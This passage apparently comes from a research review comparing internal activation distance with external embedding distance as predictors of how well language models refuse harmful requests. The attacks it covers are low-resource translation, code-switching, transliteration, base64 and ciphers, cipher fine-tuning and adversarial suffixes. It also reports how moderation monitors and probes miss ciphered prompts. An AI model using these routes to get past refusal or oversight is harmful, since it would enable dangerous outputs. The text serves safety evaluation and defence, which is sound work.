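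Five of these languages (German, Korean, Russian, Thai and Yoruba) also have silhouette scores for two of the models:

| Rank correlation with refusal, five languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT similarity after back-translation | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Silhouette in the model's activations | −0.2 | 0.8 |

SBERT compared English with English and never processed the Yoruba or Korean text, so its score mainly reflects how much meaning was lost in two rounds of machine translation. A softened translation can lower refusal by itself, and Google probably translates worst into the languages that the evaluated models also know least. The silhouette also doesn't measure internal distance. The result therefore doesn't show that external distance tracks refusal better than internal distance, but it does suggest using back-translation similarity as a simple baseline. Internal distance adds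 little unless it predicts refusal across languages better than that baseline does.

None of these experiments measured how far an embedding model places the Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik text itself from English. One can guess that a multilingual embedding model would place Belarusian fairly close, because it resembles Russian, and Bashkir farthest, because it has little training text. If so, external distance would rank the languages roughly by refusal too. But the earlier comparison of six embedding models on Tamil shows how much the distances would depend on the model.

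### Directions that don't line up but still work

Ivanova also tested whether refusal directions from poorly covered languages affect refusal elsewhere. High initial compliance makes this hard to see. A model that already answers 92% of harmful requests in Tajik can't answer many more, so she measured what share of the remaining refusals disappeared:

$$\Delta=\frac{c_{\text{after}}-c_{\text{before}}}{1-c_{\text{before}}}$$

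Here $c$ is the compliance rate before or after erasing a direction. Erasing the English direction removed most of the remaining refusals in all three added languages. Erasing the Belarusian direction was nearly as effective, except in Bashkir, where $\Delta$ was 0.13. Erasing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and increased refusal in Bashkir.

In Ivanova's experiments, erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian ($\Delta$ = 0.63) and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English ($\Delta$ = 0.30). These effects are large, though smaller than those of the English direction. They seem inconsistent with her conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to change refusal reliably in any language, at least for Tajik.

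The Bashkir direction may be weak because it is a noisy average over few prompts. The method she follows discards harmful prompts on which the model's first token doesn't suggest a refusal. With compliance near 88%, perhaps only about 30 of some 260 Bashkir training prompts would be left.

At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English refusal direction, the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Yet adding the English direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can evidently respond to the English direction in a language whose own harmful and harmless prompts don't differ along it. The Bashkir direction lines up better with the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. A tester who measures internal distance only at the best layer for English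 could therefore miss a refusal signal at a different depth in another language.

### Four ways to alter the same request

*Minionese* (2026) covers more languages, with 18 in four tiers, from English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in Tier 4. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The paper also alters each prompt in four ways, which the bread question illustrates.

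| Alteration | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate the whole prompt | Báwo ni mo ṣe lè ṣe búrẹ́dì? |
| Code-switching | Translate only the words that distinguish the prompt from its twin | How do I make búrẹ́dì? |
| Transliteration | Translate the prompt, then write it in another script | Kak ispech khleb? (Russian in Latin letters) |
| Translationese | Translate it, translate it back, then translate it again | Yoruba again, perhaps with slightly different wording |

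With plain translation, the share of harmful requests that Llama didn't refuse rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to nearly 80% in Tier 4. In Tier 4 it was about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. The tiers predict refusal only roughly, since Qwen and Aya failed to refuse 96% and 95% of the requests in Swahili, a Tier 3 language.

*Minionese* also gives a "refuse" percentage for each tier, with all four alterations combined:

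| | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Tier 2 | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| Tier 3 | 31% | 50% | 31% |

These figures are probably the share of language-and-alteration combinations in which the model mostly refused, rather than refusal rates. Tier 3 has four languages and four alterations, or 16 combinations, and 31% is 5 of 16. The other figures also fit this reading. If so, the fall from Tier 2 to Tier 3 shows that refusal dropped below half in many more combinations, but not that refusal itself fell as sharply. For Tier 4, the paper reports that Aya mostly complied in 95% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with Aya's average of 35% for translation.

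**Transliteration** had its largest effect on languages with non-Latin scripts. The non-refusal rate for romanized Korean was 98% on Aya and 99% on Llama. On Llama, it was 97% for romanized Chinese and 99% for romanized Hindi. However, *Minionese* counts every coherent non-refusal as a success and doesn't separately check comprehension. Chinese written in Latin letters without tone marks is ambiguous because one syllable can stand for many characters, so a small model may not understand it.

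The results for languages already written in Latin letters are odd. Qwen failed to refuse 90% of ordinary Scottish Gaelic requests but 0% of the transliterated ones, even though transliteration should have changed the text very little. The reported differences from the English baseline are also inconsistent, because Qwen's rate is 0% for both transliterated Yoruba and transliterated Gaelic, yet one is listed as 38 points below English and the other as 44. Until someone explains these figures, the claim that script determines the effect of transliteration is safer for non-Latin scripts than for Latin ones.

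An embedding model would probably place a prompt in romanized Korean far from both its Korean-script and English versions. This is an inference from the fact that embedding models train mostly on pairs in each language's usual script, and that tokenizers split romanized text into quite different fragments. The activation and embedding distances might then both be large, and if so, these prompts couldn't show which one tracks refusal better.

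**Code-switching** is a more useful test. Llama didn't refuse 82% of the mostly English prompts with some words in Yoruba, and Aya didn't refuse 62%. *Minionese* suggests that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language, but doesn't test that mechanism. A simpler explanation may be that the model can't interpret the translated words, which are exactly the ones that make the request harmful, so it processes only the harmless English around them. That can't be the whole explanation for every language. As noted earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that a model refused less when the harmful part was in Chinese or Spanish than when the instruction was in those languages, even on prompts the model understood.

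An embedding model would likely place a code-switched request near the English reference set because they share most of their words. External distance would then predict little or no drop in refusal, which would be wrong for Yoruba on Llama. The embedding model might also place the harmless twin just as close, if it can't process the Yoruba words either. We don't know whether internal distance would predict refusal better. The paper reports probe accuracies and angles for plain translation, so its account of what happens inside the models under code-switching and transliteration is based mainly on refusal rates.

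Translationese can also reduce refusal, even though it would probably hardly change external distance. For Korean on Aya, the share of requests not refused rose from 14% after one translation to 51% after round-trip translation. For Hindi on Llama, it rose from 15% to 48%. The wording may have changed in a way that weakened refusal, or the extra translations may have softened the request. The back-translation check described earlier would help distinguish these explanations.

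### When the model registers harm and answers anyway

Aziz and colleagues found that models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages and still answer the harmful ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the average harmful English request scores 10 along the harmfulness direction, the average harmless one scores 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. In Yoruba the averages are 5 and −1. A classifier with its threshold at 2 would separate the Yoruba groups quite well, but the model would still answer most of the harmful requests because their average score is below 6.

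Aziz and colleagues tested 23 languages. An activation direction computed from the ten highest-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. Adding the direction to the activations restored much of the lost refusal, and low-resource languages needed it added at greater strength. One or two labelled prompts of each kind in the target language often improved a classifier's threshold.

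This gives testers a reason to prefer distance along the refusal direction to measures of separation. In the invented example, the harmful Yoruba requests have moved 5 units towards the answered prompts, so directional distance predicts fewer refusals. AUROC doesn't, because it depends only on the order of the scores within Yoruba. An external embedding model that placed the Yoruba requests close to the English ones wouldn't predict the drop either. This is an inference from averages, though, and nobody has shown that the size of the shift predicts which individual Yoruba prompts a model will answer.

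A shifted score also can't explain all the failures. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier to decide which prompts should receive an added direction that pushes the model towards refusal. In 67.8% of the cases where Qwen still answered a harmful prompt, the classifier had recognized the prompt as harmful and the method had added the direction. On Gemma the figure was only 6.3%. Some of the refusals in Yoruba may also have little to do with harm. Without the intervention, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones.

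Even the size of the Yoruba drop is uncertain. Aziz and colleagues, who used GPT-4o mini as the judge, found that Gemma refused 66.6% of harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues, who translated the answers into English and judged them with WildGuard, found a refusal rate of about 43% on what appear to be the same prompts. A gap this large between two judges could easily change which distance seems to track refusal better.

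*Minionese* also reports that in Tier 3, harm can be read from the activations even though refusal is missing. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations in each language, reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards in Tiers 1 to 3. In Yoruba and Zulu, they approached chance in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues found no language close to chance, but their harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so topic and style could help separate them from the harmful ones. *Minionese* used matched harmless twins, which is a harder test. Some of the apparent harm signal in low-resource languages may therefore reflect topic.

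The paper's explanation is that the harm signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal. If a stronger harm signal produces a stronger refusal signal, the two should rise together across languages. They did on Qwen, with a correlation of 0.53, but the correlations were negative on Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68), which doesn't fit this explanation well.

### Language fades in the middle layers, and refusal comes late

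In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) followed these signals layer by layer in Sarvam-30B, an Indian mixture-of-experts reasoning model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The prompts were 100 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

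A probe trained to identify the language was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers therefore lose much of the information about language, and later layers recover it, presumably because the model has to produce text in some language. At layer 11, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations pointed in almost the same direction in every language, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The difference was longer in English (37.4) than in the other languages (22 to 25), which again suggests a weaker signal outside English.

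The difference between refused and answered prompts grew steadily towards the last layer and was nearly orthogonal to the harmfulness direction. To test whether harmfulness still influences refusal, Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 while the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. Adding the harmfulness direction for a single step did not have the same effect because its influence faded within about two layers, so it had to be added for every token the model generated.

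The results for internal distance could thus depend on the layer where it is measured. The study didn't measure distance from a reference set, but its language probe suggests that translations would be closest to English around layer 11. Distance at that layer might predict only a small drop in refusal, even in a language where refusal fails. In the last layers, translations would be farther from English, partly because of refusal and partly because the model is preparing to write in another language. Measuring distance along the refusal direction would help separate the two causes.

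The direction had to be added at every step, which also suggests that much of the decision to refuse may happen as a reasoning model like Sarvam writes. Internal distance at the end of the input may therefore have less of an advantage in such a model. Kompella and Mahajan checked parts of their account on a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. But they ran it without reasoning, so their claims about refusal during generation are based only on Sarvam.

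We can again only infer where an external embedding model would place these prompts. It would probably place Hindi close to English, which would predict a small drop. Tamil is less certain, because all six models in the LionGuard comparison placed it farther from English than Malay or Chinese.

### Why one study finds parallel directions and another finds wide angles

A cosine similarity of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of about 26°. *Minionese* reports principal angles of 40° to 65° between English and the other Tier 1 languages and 85° to 90° for Tier 4. Two directions at 90° are orthogonal. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in another.

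The models and languages differ, but so do the estimators. Kompella and Mahajan subtract one average from another. *Minionese* builds its subspaces from the weights of trained probes, and a probe gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within each group. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by (1, 1) in both English and Zulu. In English the variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 0.1, and in Zulu they are 0.1 and 1. Dividing each difference by its variance gives the best weights for separating the groups:

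| | Difference of averages | Variances | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | 1, 0.1 | (1, 10) |
| Zulu | (1, 1) | 0.1, 1 | (10, 1) |

The differences of averages are identical, so the angle between them is 0°. The probe weights have a cosine similarity of 20/101, or about 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 79°. Both calculations are correct, but the difference of averages describes where the harmful prompts lie relative to the harmless ones, while the probe weights describe which combination of coordinates best tells them apart.

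Chance can widen the angles further. *Minionese* has 770 prompts per language and alteration, but each activation has roughly 4,000 numbers, so many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. The tester can measure this effect by fitting one probe to each half of the English prompts. If the angle between those two probes is 50°, an angle of 60° between the English and French probes is little evidence of a difference between the languages.

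Taking the difference of averages biases the comparison when every language uses translations of the same 100 pairs. Any difference between the harmful texts and their counterparts, including topic, will produce similar directions across languages as long as the model understands the translations. Parallel directions therefore show that the model represents some of the same meaning in each language, but not necessarily that it has a shared concept of harm.

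The estimators can't explain everything, however. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) also subtracted averages, but found little alignment in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. At layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between the English direction and the direction from literal translations was mostly between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46, compared with −0.15 for Swahili in Mistral.

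Low similarity can coexist with the high AUROC that Aziz and colleagues report. If harmful and harmless prompts in a language are 10 units apart on average, and the direction between them has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the English direction, they still differ by 1 unit along the English direction. With a standard deviation of 0.4 along that direction, the AUROC would be about 0.96. Negative similarities are harder to reconcile with a high AUROC. In Llama, the similarity for Amharic was −0.15, so harmful Amharic prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite order in a Llama model, but they used a direction from ten languages, an earlier layer and different prompts. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik also show that using one fixed layer can make directions seem less aligned than they are at other layers.

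Oppong and colleagues interpret the low alignment as a sign that the models understand that a request is harmful but fail to connect this to refusal. Their behavioural evidence for this is weak. They calculate that the models had about a 1% chance of starting with one of a set of standard refusal phrases, and treat this as a failure to refuse in nearly 99% of cases. But a model can refuse in other words or switch to another language. Native speakers also found much of the output in Twi and Amharic repetitive, copied from the prompt or corrupted, which suggests that the models often didn't understand the requests. At least one example does support their reading, in which Mistral gave a fluent, harmful answer to a request in Swahili.

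## Base64 and ciphers

A model that knows little Yoruba may still understand a few words of a Yoruba request, but it may understand nothing in base64 or an unfamiliar cipher. Its activations then mostly reflect an odd string of characters, and if it doesn't refuse, that's because it doesn't know what the user wants. If the model can decode the text, its activations may be close to those for the plain-English request. An external embedding model that can't decode the text will probably place it far from the plain-English request, whether or not the prompted model can decode it.

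This is a reason to expect internal distance to track refusal better than external distance on encoded prompts, as long as models refuse the harmful requests they decode. *Jailbroken* showed with base64 prompts that models don't always refuse them.

### How much models can read

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five models from 2024 to decode text in nine codes and ciphers. They gave the models one worked example of each method and asked them to reason in writing. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by averaging exact matches, overlap in words and phrases, and similarity of spelling.

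Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at least 0.96 on three of the simplest methods, including Morse code. GPT-4o scored 0.96 and 0.94 on two of them but 0.39 on the third, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large never scored above 0.26. All five models failed on Bacon's cipher, which is easy for a person who knows the rule. Maskey and colleagues suggest the cipher is rare in training data, and it also multiplies the number of tokens by about eight.

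A Morse code prompt's external embedding distance is the same for all five of these models. If their refusals differ because only some of them can read Morse code, external distance can't reflect that difference.

### Before and after a model learns a cipher

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled test of this argument in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained probes to detect harmful biological requests from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They chose five ciphers that the model couldn't read and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, using chat conversations written in the cipher and examples that explained its rules. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to ciphered text in the model before and after this fine-tuning.

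Their main probe scores each token with a linear function of the attention outputs at every layer. It averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. The table shows its AUROC.

| Kind of cipher | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turns characters into numbers (two ciphers) | 61.3%, 61.5% | 98.0%, 97.1% |
| Replaces letters with other letters | 61.5% | 98.7% |
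| Rearranges letters within words (two ciphers) | 62.0%, 64.2% | 98.8%, 98.9% |

Across the main probe and three others, AUROC was between 57% and 67% before the model learned the cipher and between 96% and 99% after. On plain text, the main probe reached 99.9%.

He and colleagues didn't run an external embedding model, but we know what it would have shown. Write $g(x)$ for the external vector of a ciphered prompt $x$ and $f_\theta(x)$ for its vector in an evaluated model with weights $\theta$. Fine-tuning changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, so it can change $f_\theta(x)$ and any distance based on it. The external vector doesn't depend on $\theta$, so

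$$D_{\text{external}}(x;\theta_1)-D_{\text{external}}(x;\theta_0)=0$$

whatever the model has learned. If learning the cipher makes the model start refusing a request, or start answering it, external distance can't predict the change.

A tester who knows the encoding could decode the prompt before embedding it, but the external distance would still be the same for every model. Base64 decodes to exactly the original text, so the distance would equal that of the plain-English request and predict no refusal drop for any model, including models that can't read base64.

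Decoding a prompt first helps an external model judge whether it is harmful. Maskey and colleagues placed Llama Guard, a separate moderation model, either before or after GPT-4o. With no filter, GPT-4o exactly decoded 76% of harmful instructions written in a simple alphabet shift. When Llama Guard checked the ciphered input, the figure was 73%. When it checked GPT-4o's decoded output, the figure fell to 7%, while 91% of the harmless texts still came through correctly.

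### What the before-and-after result leaves open

He and colleagues did not measure distance or refusal. A linear probe's score is more like a position along a harmfulness direction than a distance across the whole space, so a ciphered prompt could score as harmful and still be far from every plain-English request.

The topic may have made the task easier. In one of the main test sets, the harmful examples came from attempts to extract dangerous biological information and the harmless ones from ordinary chatbot conversations, so a probe could separate many of them by recognizing biology. A second set contained both acceptable and unacceptable conversations about biology. On plain text, the probe's log-space AUROC, a version that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, was 96.0% on the first set and 68.3% on the second. The cipher experiment appears to have used the first set, because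 its baseline was 99.9%.

The probes also monitor a conversation while the model writes its reply, so part of the signal may come from the reply. A tester who reads the activations only at the end of the prompt might find a weaker signal.

Even so, the size of the change is hard to explain unless the fine-tuned models had recovered some of the meaning, because the probes and the encoding stayed the same. The results for ordinary languages fit this explanation. A probe that He and colleagues trained only on English reached an AUROC of 99.7% on text in other languages without any fine-tuning of the model, presumably because Llama could already read much of it.

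To test refusal with this experiment, the tester would sample answers to each ciphered request and measure both distances before and after the fine-tuning. The tester has to run the reference set through the fine-tuned model again, since fine-tuning also changes the reference set's activations. Because fine-tuning can weaken refusal by itself, the tester also needs a control copy, fine-tuned for equally long on the same conversations in plain English. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten apparently harmless examples made a model comply with 80.8% of harmful requests. Without the control, the tester might attribute that kind of weakened refusal to the cipher.

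Probes on attention or feed-forward outputs did better than probes on the residual stream in all three model families that He and colleagues tested. On the chemistry data, probes on feed-forward outputs scored 7 to 12 points higher in log-space AUROC. Testers should therefore save attention and feed-forward outputs too, and check them before concluding from the residual stream that a model shows no sign of decoding.

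### Monitoring models trained on ciphers

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* studies defences against an attack in which a customer uses a company's fine-tuning service to teach a model a cipher and then to answer harmful requests written in it. The researchers built a benchmark with seven ciphers, using Llama 3.1 70B, and compared four ways to detect the harmful prompts. Five of the ciphers produce visibly scrambled text, while the other two hide a message inside ordinary-looking sentences.

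| Monitor | Harmful prompts detected, scrambled text | Harmful prompts detected, hidden messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 0% | 0%, 0.2% |
| A Claude Sonnet model, told to look for ciphers | 100% | 45.8%, 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model, asked to judge the prompt | 99.7–99.9% | 87.4%, 88.5% |
| Probe on the fine-tuned model's activations | 96.8–100% | 100%, 99.3% |

The probe is a linear classifier that reads the last token at layer 32. The researchers trained it on activations from several fine-tuned copies of Llama, covering four of the ciphers and a range of ordinary tasks. On the three held-out ciphers, it detected 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful prompts. It did worst on a cipher of the same type as two in the training data, and the Claude monitor and the fine-tuned model's own judgement both did better on that cipher. On the ordinary tasks, which included both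 harmful and harmless prompts in plain English, the probe was at least 99.6% accurate.

OpenAI's moderation model is the nearest equivalent here to an external embedding model. It is a separate model that reads the text without access to the cipher, and it missed nearly everything. The Claude monitor is also external and did very well on scrambled text, but its instructions were to treat encoded content as suspicious, so it could score 100% by detecting that the text was a cipher. This would also explain why it did much worse when the message was hidden in ordinary sentences.

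The probe has the same problem. Every ciphered prompt in the benchmark was harmful, because the researchers did not define harmless use of the cipher-trained models. A probe that detected ciphers, or the models trained on them, could therefore do as well on this part of the test as a probe that detected harm. The before-and-after experiment is stronger evidence on this point because it compared harmful and harmless ciphered text.

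For the same reason, another of the study's findings is hard to interpret. The researchers fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left, then repeated this several hundred times. The first 100 or so probes were almost perfect, and accuracy stayed above chance until around the 300th. They concluded that harm occupies many directions. But scrambled text probably also differs from plain text in many directions, and two fine-tuned copies of a model may differ from each other in many directions too. Telling these explanations apart would require harmless ciphered prompts.

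Even if the probe detects harm, its score would predict refusal poorly, as MLPM's did for Mistral, because these models had learned to answer harmful requests in the cipher. They were trained specifically not to refuse, so they provide little evidence about ordinary models.

### Why a plain-English probe worked in only one of the studies

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a probe needs ciphered examples in its training data. He et al. trained their probes without any of the five ciphers and still reached 96% to 99%. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, and adding one cipher family to its training data greatly improved it.

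Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. He and colleagues report AUROC, which doesn't change if a cipher lowers every prompt's score by the same amount. The defence study reports how many harmful prompts exceed a fixed threshold, and that number can fall sharply after such a shift. The training also differed. He and colleagues trained their models to read and write a cipher, while the defence study went on to train for harmful answers, which may have changed how the model represents harmful requests. A probe that reads one token at one layer also uses less information than one that reads many tokens at every layer.

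A tester who sets a threshold for "near" on plain English could run into the same trouble. Comparing each harmful request with its harmless twin helps detect this. If encoding moves both by the same amount, the cipher has shifted the scale. If only the harmful request moves towards the answered prompts, something specific to that request has changed.

### When the model decodes only part of the text

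Models can also decode text into something fluent but wrong. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives harmless examples from GPT-4, which correctly decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from ROT13 but produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it" when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of two letters instead of 13. ROT13 is about 60 times more common than the two-letter shift in internet text. Unusual wording caused errors even in ROT13, where "Annathon" became "Annabeth" and "Copyright Users" became "Prophetic Users".

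If a model misreads an encoded "How do I make bread?" as "How do I make beads?", its activations should resemble those for a question about crafts. The word that makes a request harmful is often one of the less common ones, so it may be the first that the model gets wrong, and the model would then answer a harmless question that the user didn't ask.

Maskey and colleagues' scores help distinguish misreadings from refusals to decode. A refusal shares almost no words with the correct text, so it lowers exact matches and word overlap together. A misreading of one word spoils the exact match but leaves most of the overlap. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

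| | Exact match, harmless texts | Exact match, harmful instructions | Word overlap, harmless texts | Word overlap, harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted alphabet | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Reversed alphabet | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With the shifted alphabet, exact matches and overlap both fell by 0.35, which looks like outright refusal to decode about a third of the harmful instructions. With the reversed alphabet, exact matches fell by 0.32 but overlap by only 0.09, so most of the failures were probably small changes in wording. Maskey and colleagues attribute such changes to safety training, which they think suppresses exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones. They may be right, but their harmful and harmless texts also differed in length and vocabulary, and rarer words are harder to decode.

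The harmless sentences in the comprehension check should therefore contain words about as rare as those in the test requests.

A third measure could account for partial decoding. The tester can ask the evaluated model to restate the encoded text in plain English, then give the restatement to the external embedding model. If the evaluated model decodes the text correctly, the distance is about the same as for the original request. If it garbles the text, the distance usually changes. This measure depends on what the evaluated model understood but doesn't require access to its weights. It won't work when the model declines to restate a harmful request. No published study seems to have tested it as a predictor of refusal.

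### When decoding happens during written reasoning

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much decoding it can do while it reads. If it writes out the decoded text, that text becomes new input, and the model can then process the request as ordinary English. The activation at the end of the prompt is computed before this happens, so internal distance measured there could be large even when the model goes on to decode the request correctly and refuse it.

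Maskey and colleagues let their models reason in writing, so their scores don't show how much the models had decoded by the end of the prompt. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, examined activations while a model wrote its reasoning. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its reasoning in ROT13 and its final answers in English. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step, choosing the next token, to activations from an earlier layer. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

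In the later-middle layers, the favoured token was often the English version of the word the model was writing in ROT13. The match was best around layer 58 and poor at layer 40. Verma and colleagues found the greatest similarity between languages at layer 57 of another Llama model of the same size, so these layers may represent meaning similarly across languages and simple ciphers.

However, Fang and Marks asked their questions in plain English, so the model had processed their meaning before it wrote any ROT13. They also created the training data by converting the model's own English reasoning, which may have led it to keep using English representations internally. Their result shows that activations can stay close to English while a model writes in a cipher, but they didn't test whether this also happens when a model reads one.

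Examples in the prompt can also teach a model part of a cipher. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced many of the words in product reviews with unrelated words, either by a fixed rule or at random. With 50 labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged whether a review was positive or negative 82.6% of the time under the fixed rule and 72.5% of the time under random replacement, so it must have learned something about the rule without any change to its weights. The logit lens also showed that, as a replaced word recurred, the deeper layers came to favour the replacement over the original, but the researchers call this evidence weak. It shows that the model predicts the new word, but not that the model gives it the activations of the old one.

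A worked example in the prompt could therefore change both the model's comprehension of the prompt and the internal activation distance. If the comprehension check includes one, the test prompts should too.

The next table lists what to expect in each case, assuming the external embedding model can't decode the text. Apart from the far external distance, these are inferences that nobody has measured directly.

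| What the evaluated model does | Internal distance at the end of the prompt | Internal distance after written reasoning | External distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't decode the text | Far | Far | Far |
| Misreads it as another request | Depends on the misreading | Depends on the misreading | Far |
| Decodes it only by writing it out | Far | Near | Far |
| Decodes it while reading | Near | Near | Far |

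The tester can find out which case applies by asking harmless encoded questions with written reasoning turned off. If the model answers correctly, it decoded enough of the text while reading. If it answers correctly only with reasoning on, the tester should also measure internal distance just after the model writes out the decoded request, and average it over several samples. The tester should record refusals separately with reasoning on and off, because the setting may affect them too.

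### What stronger models change

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) reports a control test in which recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal. For models this capable, confusion can no longer explain much of a drop in refusals on base64 prompts. If such a model refuses encoded requests as reliably as plain ones, a large external distance will wrongly predict a drop. If it answers them, external distance will correctly predict the overall drop for base64 but might not identify which requests the model answers.

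Internal distance could do better, but outside testers can't measure it because the developers of these models don't publish the weights. Open models are easier to study but are often worse at reading ciphers. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, small Llama models reasoned poorly in a cipher they had learned, and the gap between plain text and cipher narrowed as model size increased. He et al. nonetheless found a strong harm signal in an 8-billion-parameter model, so a model may need less skill to recognize the subject of a ciphered request than to answer it well. If so, some models will detect that a request is harmful but be unable to give a useful answer to it.

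External embedding models may also improve. An embedding model built from a language model that reads base64 well might keep some of that ability after contrastive training, which could bring its distance for a base64 prompt closer to the internal distance. The tester should therefore repeat the U-Score check on base64 for each new embedding model.

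## Adversarial suffixes

An adversarial suffix is a string that a program optimizes to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It goes after the request and usually looks like gibberish, but the request itself stays in plain English.

An adversarial suffix leaves the request readable, so the embedding model may place it close to the refused requests even though the evaluated model now answers it. External distance would then predict too small a drop in refusal. Ciphers can cause the opposite error, because external distance can be large even though the evaluated model still refuses.

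### How far a suffix moves the external vector

No published study seems to have measured how far adversarial suffixes move prompts in an embedding model's space. The closest measurements are in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024), which inserted meaningless placeholder text into essays, reviews and other documents. When the inserted text was 20% as long as the document and came at the end, the average cosine similarity to the original was between 0.963 and 0.999, depending on how the models encode word order. When the text came at the beginning, the similarity was between 0.819 and 0.981.

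A suffix can be much longer than the request, so these figures may not carry over to short prompts. Many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens, which is called mean pooling. Suppose the $n$ tokens of a request and the $m$ tokens of a suffix have average vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the request with and without the suffix is then

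$$\cos = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+m^2}}$$

For a suffix one fifth as long as the request, the formula gives 0.98, which is close to what Lee and colleagues measured. For a 20-token suffix after a 10-token request, it gives only 0.45. The true value could be higher if the embedding model has learned to give meaningless tokens little weight. The formula doesn't apply to models such as Qwen3 Embedding that use only the final token's vector. In those models, the effect of a suffix depends on how strongly the final token attends to it.

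Embedding models also tend to give more weight to the beginning of a text. On one dataset in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large placed full texts closer to their beginnings (similarity 0.87) than to their ends (0.73). This should reduce the influence of a suffix. Lee and colleagues suspect that the bias arises because training cuts off the ends of long texts, so models see fewer examples of later positions. If they are right, the bias may be weaker in a 30-token prompt, where every token is in an early position.

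Truncation can also hide a suffix completely. If the request alone fills the embedding model's maximum input, that model discards the suffix and the external distance doesn't change, while the evaluated model may still read the whole prompt.

### What optimization changes inside the model

Arditi and colleagues tested Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They included the random suffix to separate the effect of optimization from that of adding strange text. The cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

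Attention heads are the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from other tokens. With the adversarial suffix, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction attended less to the instruction and more to the suffix.

This 2024 experiment used one model and one adversarial suffix, but later work supports it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that suffixes dominate attention at the few formatting tokens just before the answer, and that the effect is stronger for suffixes that work on more requests. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that suffixes shift activations along several safety-related directions. Pushing the activations back reduced harmful answers without increasing refusals of harmless requests, which suggests that the shifts help cause the harmful answers.

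An embedding model has no obvious reason to treat a random suffix differently from an optimized one. This leads to the following expectations, of which the external column is an inference:

| Version of a refused request | External distance | Signal along the refusal direction | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | Near | Strong | Refusal |
| Random suffix | Slightly or much farther, depending on length | Still strong | Refusal |
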